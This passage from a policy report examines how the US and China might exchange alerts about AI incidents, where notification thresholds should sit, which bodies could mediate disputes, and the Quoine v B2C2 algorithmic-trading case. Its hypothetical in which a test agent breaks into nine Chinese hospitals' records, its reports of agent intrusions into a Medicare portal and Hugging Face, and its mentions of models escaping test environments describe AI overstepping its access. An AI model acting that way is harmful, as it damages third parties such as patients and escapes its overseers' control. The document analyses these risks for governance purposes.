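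A coordinating group led by representatives that each government appoints would run the dialogue, with subgroups for particular subjects. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, on both the civilian and the military side. Existing defense channels would handle physical incidents involving military AI, such as an encounter between drones. The governments would introduce the arrangement in phases, which makes sense because they can't agree on what to report until they have agreed on what an incident is.

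Godek and Elmgren argue that dialogues between Washington and Beijing last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Their own proposal does better on regularity than on narrow scope. It covers definitions, domestic rules, industry and military AI, so each side would have many subjects to quarrel about and many meetings it could cancel.

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose the smaller design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations that followed the May summit. Their channel would only carry messages. Participation would be voluntary, and neither side would make commitments that the other could enforce. The channel would deal with dangers that both governments share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and theft of a model by a third party. Attacks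 that one government blames on the other would go elsewhere, as would intelligence, attribution and arguments over AI policy.

Elmgren and Koh give several reasons for building a new channel. None of the existing lines between the two governments is staffed by people who can judge an AI incident. The telephone link between the defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the older Beijing–Washington hotline after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after the Hainan collision in 2001. Civilians would therefore run the new channel, perhaps the State Department and CAISI on one side and the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China on the other. The Cyberspace Administration already reviews Chinese models before release. The two sides would exchange messages regularly in quiet times to keep the line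 working.

The two designs are compatible. Elmgren and Koh say their channel could be part of a standing dialogue or run alongside it, and the arrangement the governments agreed to in September looks much like that combination. The choice between the designs matters mainly if the governments manage to build only one, and the narrow channel would be quicker to build.

### Where to set the threshold

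At least four thresholds for notification have been suggested. The US proposal in September covered national security events. Elmgren and Koh would include events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The CCTV account referred to models that escape or go out of control.

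The table applies them to four hypothetical incidents. Some of the answers are debatable, which is a reason to agree on examples in advance.

| Incident | National security event | Danger needing an urgent, large-scale response | Unauthorized access by an agent | Escape or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent disables a foreign hospital network | Perhaps | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| An agent reads private files on a foreign statistics site | Unlikely | No | Yes | Probably |
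| A model leaves its test environment but stays on its developer's computers | Unlikely | No | No | Yes |
| Criminals steal a frontier model | Yes | Probably | No | No |

The first two thresholds depend on how much harm an incident does, but the government that has to send the alert knows least about the harm because it occurs in the other country. An American developer can see in its own records that its agent entered a server in China, but not that surgeons there are waiting for patient files. The sender can apply a threshold based on access with the information it has.

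The sender also has too little reason to warn. Suppose that an alert does 1 unit of harm to the sending government through embarrassment, whether or not the incident is real. Silence about a real incident does 50 units of harm, of which 5 fall on the sender through retaliation. An alert is then worth sending for the two countries together whenever the chance of a real incident is above 2 percent, but for the sender alone only when it is above 20 percent. With these numbers, a government free to use its own judgment will stay silent when the chance is between 2 and 20 percent, even though both countries would have preferred, in advance, a rule requiring it to warn.

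A low threshold also has a drawback, because officials who get an urgent call about every stray agent will soon stop responding quickly. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers, based on the distinction the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Minor intrusions could then go into a regular summary, while incidents that are still under way or whose effects are unknown would require an immediate alert.

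### A hospital network goes down

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on incidents like an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing an agent that collects health statistics. At 10 a.m. in China, 6 p.m. the previous day in California, the agent breaks into the records system of nine hospitals in a Chinese province. It changes some settings to get at the data, and the system crashes.

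In the first hour, doctors lose access to patient files and the hospitals turn ambulances away. Hospital technicians suspect criminals demanding a ransom. They disconnect what they can and call the police.

In the third hour, an alarm goes off at the American company, and an engineer stops the agent. She can see that it entered a server in China, but she cannot tell from the address that the server belongs to a hospital.

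By the fourth hour, Chinese investigators have traced the traffic to computers rented from an American cloud provider. This is weak proof of origin, because a criminal in any country or an American intelligence agency could have rented the same machines. If the channel lets the victim ask questions, the Chinese side can now send the address and ask whether anyone in the United States recognizes it. That would be most useful when a developer has noticed nothing, as happened at first with the Medicare portal.

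The next step depends on domestic reporting duties. If American rules made the company tell CAISI within two hours of discovering a foreign intrusion, the government would know by the fifth hour. If reporting is up to the company, its lawyers may want to establish the facts first, as OpenAI did before it wrote to Australia. Triolo says both governments first need rules requiring the major developers to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the governments may have nothing to send through the channel, even if it works perfectly.

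In the sixth hour, officials at CAISI and the State Department decide whether the incident crosses the threshold. They might reasonably wait until they know more under a rule about national security events, but under a rule about access they send a first notice immediately. In it, they report that an American company's agent entered a server at a given address, that the company stopped the agent at a given time, and that more information will follow.

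The notice reaches Beijing in the seventh hour, just before 5 p.m. A duty officer at the foreign ministry passes it to the Cyberspace Administration, whose technicians compare it with the hospitals' logs. The times and addresses match. This shows that the Americans know which machines were involved, but the break-in could still have been deliberate, because a government whose spies had blundered could send the same message. The company's record of the agent's instructions and commands would be more convincing, especially if it shows the agent looking for statistics.

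By the eighth hour, secrecy is the main obstacle. Sharing the record would reveal the flaw that the agent used, in software that American hospitals may also run, and would show Chinese experts what an American frontier model can do. The company also worries about lawsuits. A sensible compromise is to send a list of every setting the agent changed and withhold the method until the software's maker has repaired the flaw. The affected hospitals might then restore their records that evening. Otherwise they may have to rebuild the machines one by one, because they can't be sure what else the intruder did.

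A patient whose ambulance went to a more distant hospital dies in the twelfth hour, and the news spreads online. If Chinese officials have had the notice for five hours, they have some reason to call the event an accident, though they may decide not to. If they have heard nothing, they know only that a machine at an American address crippled nine hospitals. Even if they had asked for a call on the defense link in the first hour, it would still be a day and a half away.

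### Once the two sides disagree

Suppose that two weeks later Beijing accuses the company of negligence and demands the agent's full record, along with compensation for the family and the hospitals. Washington replies that the hospitals had ignored a security update for a year. It regrets the death but considers the record the company's property.

The narrow channel can do very little at this point. It can carry further technical messages, and the dated notices give both governments a common record of who knew what and when. But Elmgren and Koh deliberately keep attribution and policy disputes out of it, with good reason, because an argument could lead one side to cut off contact. Because participation is voluntary, Beijing also couldn't complain of a broken promise if Washington had sent its notice three weeks late.

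The dispute could go to the standing dialogue, since one of its functions is consultation and review after an incident. A technical subgroup could compare the hospitals' logs with the company's. It might agree on a sequence of events and on how much of the damage resulted from the missing update, which would narrow the argument over money. Because industry has seats in the subgroups, the company's engineers could explain the record without handing it over. The coordinating group could then change the notification procedure if the first message had been too slow.

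The review still could not decide who pays. Both governments would judge their own case, as they did in the missile treaty commission, and either could stop the review by refusing to agree. The CCTV account wanted consequences for failing to report, but neither design provides a body to determine whether a government had failed. The governments could make it a rule of the dialogue that a deadlocked review goes to outside experts for a finding of fact. They would find this easier to accept before an incident, when neither knows whether its agent or its hospital will be involved.

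MacCarthy and Schonander propose something more modest, a regular exchange of technical practices in which the two sides don't trade concessions. In July they thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was more than anyone could reasonably hope for. They did allow for a promise to get in touch about urgent developments, and the two governments made roughly that promise in September. Their format would keep the experts talking, but a government with demands over a patient's death would have to raise them elsewhere.

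### Doubts about the channel

Many doubters point first to the unanswered calls. Elmgren and Koh reply that civilian agencies are less exposed to political shocks than armed forces. That may be true, but when Beijing canceled the military talks in August 2022, it also suspended civilian talks on climate change. Their better reply is that a government is less likely to use a channel as a bargaining chip if it fears the same incidents as the other side. There are signs that Beijing does. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of technology going out of control. Frequent test messages would also reveal any failure to answer before a real emergency, such as one affecting a hospital. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue that the two governments should make a habit of talking.

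Trump's statements also raise doubts. In September he told reporters "I'm not looking to open it up" because the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On September 29 he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, but in November he announced guardrails with him. These positions are compatible if, as the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Washington wants to manage the risks jointly and keep its lead. An alert fits both aims fairly well, since the first notice in the hospital case reveals almost nothing about how the model works, but the fuller record brings them into conflict.

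The most serious objection is that the channel addresses accidents, when deliberate attacks are the greater danger. On December 4 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool to breach several American agencies, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI. China denied it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. A channel for accidents would not have prevented this, and the attackers would have been unlikely to announce themselves. A state might even send a false notice blaming a deliberate attack on a stray AI agent.

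But governments that hack usually deny any connection. To use that trick, they would have to admit that the attack came from their country, and their notice would invite requests for the records. A channel for accidents would still be useful amid deliberate attacks, because the hospital's doctors can't tell in the first hour whether they face an accident or an attack, and neither can their government. The more often states attack each other with AI, the more likely it is that a government will mistake an accident for one more attack. The reports of December 4 therefore make the channel more useful, although they also make it harder to agree on.

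Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He may be right about the politics, but the next steps are small. The two governments have already agreed to a channel, so they need only name the offices at each end and write down a few examples of what to report.

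## Who could act as the third party

The new channel between Washington and Beijing provides no third party to help if they disagree about an incident after exchanging alerts. Most other disputes of 2026 had no obvious third party either. The candidates range from the UN Secretary-General to small nonprofits that test AI models. A good third party would be accepted by both sides, technically competent, able to keep secrets, independent, and in possession of some leverage, but no candidate meets all five criteria.

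### The United Nations

According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General may offer good offices on his own initiative, or when a party to the dispute, the Security Council or the General Assembly asks him to.

The Global Observatory's *On UN Good Offices, the Less the Council Agrees* (2026) describes how quickly a UN Secretary-General can offer to mediate. The day after Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Kurt Waldheim told the Security Council that he had already appealed to both sides and offered his help. In November he appointed Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, as his envoy, and both governments accepted him. In 1982 Javier Pérez de Cuéllar negotiated with Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, at first without any mandate from the Council. Neither effort stopped the fighting, so these cases are better evidence that a Secretary-General can start talks than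 that he can reach a settlement.

Whether the parties to a dispute accept a mediator depends heavily on the person. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had "special faith" in Pérez de Cuéllar because he had led the UN's observers at Rhodesia's elections in 1980. The Global Observatory concludes that such trust takes years to build and that nobody can create it once a crisis has begun.

This is a bad time to rely on the UN Secretary-General as a mediator. António Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports that by early December the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a successor. Some diplomats thought an under-secretary-general might have to act as caretaker. A caretaker or a newcomer would start with little personal standing in Washington or Beijing. The United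 States and China can each also veto a Secretary-General's appointment, which limits the independence of the office. Boutros Boutros-Ghali lost his chance of a second term after clashing with Washington over Bosnia.

The UN's mediators also know little about AI. The UN lists their specialties as ceasefires, constitution-making and the design of peace processes. It could hire outside experts, as it did after the Suez crisis of 1956, when the Secretary-General put a retired American general in charge of clearing the canal. The general hired a fleet of salvage vessels, which finished the job in April 1957. Engineers who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them would be harder to find than salvage crews were.

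The UN has two AI bodies, but the General Assembly designed neither to handle disputes. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI forty members, who review existing research and write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of at most two days where governments, companies and others discuss cooperation. Both bodies are limited to non-military matters, and neither can hear a complaint or demand a company's logs.

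Both bodies first appeared publicly in Geneva in July. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize their evidence. The same restraint would suit a commission of inquiry. The panel's members must also disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Parties to a dispute could reasonably choose a few of them to serve as individuals.

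The United States would be unlikely to accept the whole panel as the third party. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The Inquirer reported that an American diplomat told the assembly the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

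On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage the risks of AI. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he asked states to "begin discussions" on it, while Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop it within a year. He wanted common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He did not list a procedure for disputes, but the framework could still help a mediator, for example by providing an agreed definition of an incident.

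The UN might be most useful to small states. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that an AI developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. But Barbados would have far less influence over the developer than Australia had over OpenAI, and perhaps no evidence of its own. According to figures a UN official gave in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to such incidents, and low-income countries have six. Sending a few UN investigators to a country without such a team would be more practical help than mediation, and would also make any mediation more balanced.

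### Britain, Switzerland and Singapore

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, went to the UN in September hoping to make his country one of the "honest brokers" between nations on AI, Business Standard reported. He proposed a leading role for the AI Security Institute and a single set of global principles. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

Britain's best qualification for the role is the institute, which has tested frontier models for three years and is the best-funded government body of its kind. But its budget is modest compared with those of the companies it tests. Britain first committed £100 million over two years, which is less than the major private labs spend in a week, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House.

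Britain would find it harder to show that it is independent. Its institute lost early access to American models in 2026 and got it back only when the US government relented. The institute therefore has a reason to be careful with the United States when mediating a dispute, because the US government can cut off its access to the evidence.

Beijing has other reasons to doubt Britain. Britain shares intelligence closely with the United States, and in March 2024 it publicly blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for an attack on its Electoral Commission. China did attend Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and signed the declaration. It would probably come to another British meeting, but letting British government experts search a Chinese company's training data would be a much bigger concession.

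Britain is better placed to help its friends. In the Medicare dispute, for example, Australia and OpenAI both already worked with the institute, so it could have been the neutral expert that case lacked. Britain would have had little power to make OpenAI agree, but OpenAI was eager to repair its reputation and might have welcomed a good report from an outside body.

Britain also holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027. The group includes the United States, China and the European Union, and it became the main forum for economic cooperation after the financial crisis of 2008. As president, Britain can set the agenda and bring ministers together, which gives it a natural opportunity to offer its good offices. But the presidency lasts only a year, and the G20 has no permanent staff who could continue a mediation afterwards.

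Switzerland and Singapore have hosted AI talks, but neither has publicly offered to mediate any of the 2026 disputes. Wilkinson and colleagues name them, along with Britain and several other middle-sized powers, as possible neutral venues in a crisis.

Switzerland could act as the third party. Geneva hosted the American and Chinese talks on AI in 2024 and the Global Dialogue in July. Switzerland has also represented American interests in Iran since 1980, so its diplomats are used to carrying messages between governments that don't talk to each other. They would need to bring in technical experts, and they could offer the parties little beyond discretion and a place to meet.

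Singapore has a better technical record. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from American and Chinese universities and companies, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research and published them as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It has also invested heavily in commercial mediation. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a UN treaty that opened for signature there in 2019, makes it easier to enforce mediated commercial settlements in foreign courts. The United States and China both signed on the first day, although a signature alone does not oblige their courts to enforce such settlements. The treaty does not help governments settle political disputes, but it could help enforce a settlement between an American and a Chinese company in a dispute over copying.

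### A Chinese-led organization in Hong Kong

China led the creation of the International Organization for Mediation, or IOMed. Thirty-three states signed its convention in Hong Kong on May 30, 2025, and IOMed opened that October.

IOMed handles only international disputes, and those involving a company must concern commerce or investment. That rules out Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and probably OpenAI's with Hugging Face. OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal crossed a border but had little to do with trade or investment. The dispute between Washington and Beijing over distillation would qualify if Washington agreed to use IOMed.

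The United States almost certainly would not accept the International Organization for Mediation as a third party. China proposed the organization, hosts it and is easily its most powerful member. The United States sanctioned its first secretary-general, Teresa Cheng, in 2020, when she was Hong Kong's justice secretary, so an American company would want legal advice before signing anything with her.

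China's role would matter less in a dispute that didn't involve China. India and Pakistan accepted the World Bank as mediator over the Indus, even though the bank is based in Washington and its president has always been American or chosen by Washington. Two IOMed members could likewise take a dispute over an AI incident to Hong Kong. But the AI agent involved would probably run on an American or Chinese model, and if the model was Chinese, China would have an interest in protecting the company behind it.

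IOMed also has no known expertise in AI and very little track record of any kind. China is building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed in July to establish, according to Tanner and colleagues. It is meant to promote cooperation, but if its members asked it to handle disputes, Washington would object for much the same reasons.

### Centers for hire

The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague is more acceptable because both the United States and China belong to it. It is mainly an office that helps parties set up tribunals, commissions and mediations and administers their cases. States, state bodies, international organizations and companies can use it in almost any combination if they all agree.

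The Permanent Court has no special rules for AI. The closest are its 2011 rules for disputes about outer space, which provide for a list of specialist arbitrators and a list of scientific experts. They also let a tribunal appoint a confidentiality adviser, who studies secret material and answers specific questions about it without showing it to the other side or even to the tribunal. In the distillation dispute, such an adviser could read Anthropic's account records and report whether they pointed to a particular Chinese developer, without revealing Anthropic's detection methods.

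China has had one bad experience with the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the South China Sea case that the Philippines began in 2013. China refused to take part and rejected the award in 2016. An inquiry that only finds facts would bind China to much less, and China would help choose the people who conducted it.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, runs an arbitration and mediation center in Geneva with an office in Singapore. Any state may use it, as may companies and individuals of any nationality. Its mediators, arbitrators and experts specialize in intellectual property and technology. Several of its ordinary rules suit AI disputes well, though it has none specifically for break-ins by AI agents.

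Under the WIPO mediation rules, one party can propose mediation through the WIPO center even if the two have no mediation agreement. The center can then help the other side consider the request, and can appoint an outside neutral to do this if necessary. This would help when one company's AI agent breaks into another's computers and the two companies have had no prior dealings, because the injured company could make first contact through the center.

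WIPO also offers expert determination, in which the parties put a technical question to a specialist whose answer binds them unless they agree otherwise. Anthropic and MiniMax could ask whether a particular set of training data contained Claude's answers, and leave aside whether using those answers was wrong. The center is probably the best place for two companies to take a dispute about copying, but it has no way to pressure either of them, so MiniMax could refuse.

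JAMS is open to anyone who will pay for a neutral, and it is the only one of these centers known to have rules specifically for AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Disputes Clause and Rules* (2024) apply to arbitration when the parties have agreed to them. A party that has to reveal its AI system shows it only to experts, in a secure environment that the party sets up, and the experts may not remove anything from it. The parties choose the experts together, or the arbitrator picks them from a list JAMS keeps.

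These rules protect secrets well but give the company being inspected a good deal of control. It builds the room and loads the computers, and it could provide only part of the relevant record, as OpenAI at first did with its outside assessors. Experts working under the JAMS rules would need an arbitrator willing to order the company to disclose more.

A private firm also has a financial reason to favor repeat customers. An AI developer that puts a JAMS clause in thousands of contracts is a more valuable customer than a hospital that appears once. This risk is somewhat limited because neutrals who favored big customers would soon lose the trust of everyone else's lawyers. In its essay on AI incidents, JAMS also foresees disputes that involve no intrusion into anyone's systems, for example when one company's purchasing agent interacts badly with another's pricing system. Experienced commercial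 mediators would find such disputes familiar.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR and similar groups understand frontier models better than any diplomat or commercial mediator. In the fall of 2026, they also got much closer to the companies that build the models.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR staff members access much like an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

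OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as what it calls embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
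|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff, with other evaluators on narrower terms | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for the METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | No veto over METR's reports | Independent, but OpenAI may request delays |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

An evaluator that depends on a company for access might still be neutral in a dispute involving that company. METR and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI for everything they saw of the Hugging Face break-in, yet their report was much worse for OpenAI than the company's first account. Evaluators also depend almost entirely on their reputations. If METR slanted one report to please a company and anyone found out, its other reports would lose their value, including the favorable ones that companies want to show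 to regulators. Many other neutral parties also depend on the people they judge. Companies pay their auditors, and the parties to an arbitration pay the arbitrators.

The comparison with arbitrators is less reassuring than it looks, because both sides pay an arbitrator, while only one side gives METR access. Bank examiners are a poor comparison too, because they have legal authority and a bank that dislikes a report cannot remove them. METR has only agreements with the companies, and it may need their cooperation for its next study. The METR and Redwood assessors admitted to being cautious in their drafting, which shows that dependence can influence a report without anyone giving an order.

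OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may also make evaluators' work harder. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

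Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but the effect on an inquiry could be much the same either way. An evaluator learns a lot from employees who volunteer what the documents leave out. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who isn't sure what she may tell METR will probably tell it less. The November agreements may help if they make clear what staff may say.

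METR's suitability as a third party depends largely on who is in the dispute. Between OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have little reason to favor either because it would rely on both. In a dispute between OpenAI and Hugging Face or Australia, it would rely only on OpenAI. In a dispute with a Chinese developer, METR would be an American group with privileged access to the accuser, and no Chinese company would accept it as the only third party.

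An evaluator can therefore serve as a technical expert in most of these disputes, but it should act as the sole third party only when it has the same relationship with both sides. Better terms would make it useful in more disputes. Both parties could appoint the evaluator jointly and agree on the scope of its work. The company could promise to maintain the evaluator's access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator finds. An outsider, such as a confidentiality adviser under the Permanent Court's space rules, could decide whether a disputed redaction protects a secret, so that the other party doesn't have to rely on the company's assurance that the redacted text is unimportant.

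### Bodies that exist before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think serious international cooperation on AI may have to wait for a crisis, because the United States and China currently put national advantage first and companies resist costly rules. They write that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but "rarely create them from scratch".

Their main example is the financial crisis of 2008, when governments expanded the roles of central banks, finance ministries and the G20, all of which already existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly gave states a place to negotiate nuclear safety rules after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. When the WannaCry software locked up more than 200,000 computers in a day in 2017, Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the national response. No institution had the authority or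 a prepared procedure to coordinate an international response, and the attack led to little new cooperation.

The COVID-19 pandemic suggests that having a body in place before a crisis is not enough if the major powers don't trust it or won't let it act. The World Health Organization had existed for seventy years, but it had no power to enforce anything and was already weaker than it had been, and most governments acted on their own. The UN's scientific panel could easily end up in the same position.

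The Dogger Bank inquiry fits the argument even though Britain and Russia set up their commission only after the shooting, because the Hague Convention of 1899 had already set out how such a commission should work. The two governments had to choose the admirals and agree on the questions, but they could take most of the rest from the convention, which both had signed before the dispute.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance. They point out that American officials had a text on certain refrigerant gases ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A draft for AI inquiries could settle how the parties appoint experts, which logs the experts may see, what they may publish and who pays. The Permanent Court of Arbitration could keep the draft with a list of qualified engineers, as it does for space disputes. States and companies could then adopt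 it within days of an incident, before their lawyers had committed to positions.

Wilkinson and colleagues would also give the AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, since the institutes already test models together and have agreements with the companies. This would work best among allies. The paper suggests starting with groups of countries that already share intelligence, which is practical but makes China even less likely to accept the institutes as neutral.

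The Paris Call, a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron launched on November 9, is one attempt to prepare in advance. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed at first, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later Macron put the number at 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies, allAfrica reported.

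The declaration's signers promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". A mediator could use both promises, since early alerts and outside tests produce evidence that doesn't come only from the accused company. But the declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company can decide when a test is appropriate and how soon an alert is due. Google and Meta were not among the first signers, and neither were the United States and China, the two governments in the distillation dispute.

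Macron argued at the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before they can sell in a market. Mottley similarly wanted the power to cut off a model's access to her country in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". If a large market such as the European Union also required companies to accept an outside inquiry after a serious incident, the third party would have the leverage that nearly every candidate lacks, because a company that refused the inquiry would lose customers. No government has proposed this yet, and the Trump administration would probably treat it as an attack on American companies.

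### The candidates compared

The ratings in this table are judgments about AI disputes in particular, and some of them would change with the parties.

| Candidate | Accepted by both sides? | Competent on AI? | Able to keep secrets? | Leverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | Possibly, depending on the successor | Only with hired experts | Yes, in private talks | Public appeals and access to the Security Council | Fair, but the great powers control the appointment |
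| UN Scientific Panel | Not by Washington | Yes | Untested, since its work is public reports | None | Good on paper |
| Britain | By allies, probably not by China | Yes, through its institute | Yes, though China would fear sharing with Washington | Some, as G20 president | Weak where American models or interests are involved |
| Switzerland | Probably | Only with outside experts | Yes | Little | Good |
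| Singapore | Probably | Fair | Yes | Little | Good |
| IOMed | Not by Washington | No record | Largely untested | Little | Doubtful when China has a stake |
| Permanent Court of Arbitration | Probably, for a non-binding inquiry | Only with appointed experts | Yes | None of its own | Good |
| WIPO center | By many companies | Good on technology and copying | Yes, with rules for trade secrets | None of its own | Good |
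| JAMS | By American companies | Fair, with a list of AI experts | Yes | None of its own | Fair, because large companies bring repeat business |
| METR and similar evaluators | By American developers, less surely by their opponents | Excellent | Yes, but the company can redact | The threat of an unfavorable report | Mixed, because the company controls access |

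## Quoine v B2C2: who is bound when programs make the deal

Quoine v B2C2 is a leading case on disputes between one company's automated buyer and another's automated seller. Around midnight on April 19, 2017, with nobody watching, programs on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange traded ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, and the seller sued. In 2020 Singapore's highest court decided, by four judges to one, that the exchange had broken its contract. The judges had to decide whose knowledge counts when no person took part in a deal, and a mediator would face the same problem in a dispute over a deal made by programs.

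### How the trades happened

Quoine ran the exchange and also traded on it as a market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine's program took its prices from other exchanges and did about 98 percent of the market-making on Quoine's own. B2C2, an English company, was another market maker, and its program calculated prices from the 20 best orders on Quoine's exchange. In case there were too few orders, B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, compared with a normal price of about 0.04.

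On April 13 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders, but the error alert was off, so nobody noticed. Over the next six days other traders used up most of the remaining orders. The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine, might not be able to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's fallback price.

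B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins in 13 trades. At the market price, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoins. The customers didn't have 3,092 bitcoins. Pulsar owned about 13.5, but the exchange had sold 3,000 on its behalf. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine canceled the trades that day, with strong encouragement from Pulsar.

B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms called a filled order "irreversible", and claimed that Quoine held the bitcoins on trust for it and had no right to take them back. Quoine relied on a risk notice on its website, which allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found the notice was not part of the contract. Quoine's main defense was mistake. It argued that the two customers had believed they were paying roughly the market price, and that Boonen had chosen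 his fallback price to profit from other people's errors.

### What Boonen knew

In Singapore, one party's mistake can undo a contract only if the other party knew of it, or should have known and behaved unconscionably. Programs can't know things, so the majority looked at what Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program, had known. The program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so his intentions when he wrote it explained what it did months later. The majority asked whether he had written it knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and intending to take advantage of that. They also counted anything he learned before the trades, so a programmer who discovers a fault and lets the program keep running can't plead that he was innocent when he wrote it.

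The trial judge had believed Boonen, and the majority saw no reason to disagree. Boonen had mainly wanted to keep his program running and protect B2C2 in a very strange market. He had twice lowered the fallback price, and he did not know about Quoine's breakdown until after the trades. The majority also found that the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because it was about whether the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of the trades.

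Lord Mance, a British judge sitting on the court, dissented and would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market, a question Boonen had already answered in his email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. The majority objected that the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm without reserving a right to check the deals first.

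The majority's rule suits a busy exchange, where each trade leads to others. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to resell almost a third of the bitcoins. Mance's test is fairer for a single large deal that both sides can still undo.

B2C2 won its contract claim but failed to show that Quoine held the bitcoins on trust for it. Quoine recorded its customers' balances in a database and bought bitcoins when it ran short, much as a bank handles cash, so it owed B2C2 a debt rather than holding particular bitcoins for it. The court left the amount of damages to a later stage. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoins because their price had risen so much since 2017.

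### Programs that nobody wrote line by line

The majority's rule depends on there being a programmer whose intentions explain what the program did. An AI agent that runs on a large language model has no such programmer. The developer trains the model but does not design its individual replies, and the business that uses it may write only a few lines of instructions. Pope Leo XIV, in *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, calls such systems more "cultivated" than "built". The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have "a mind of their own", but he did not have to decide how.

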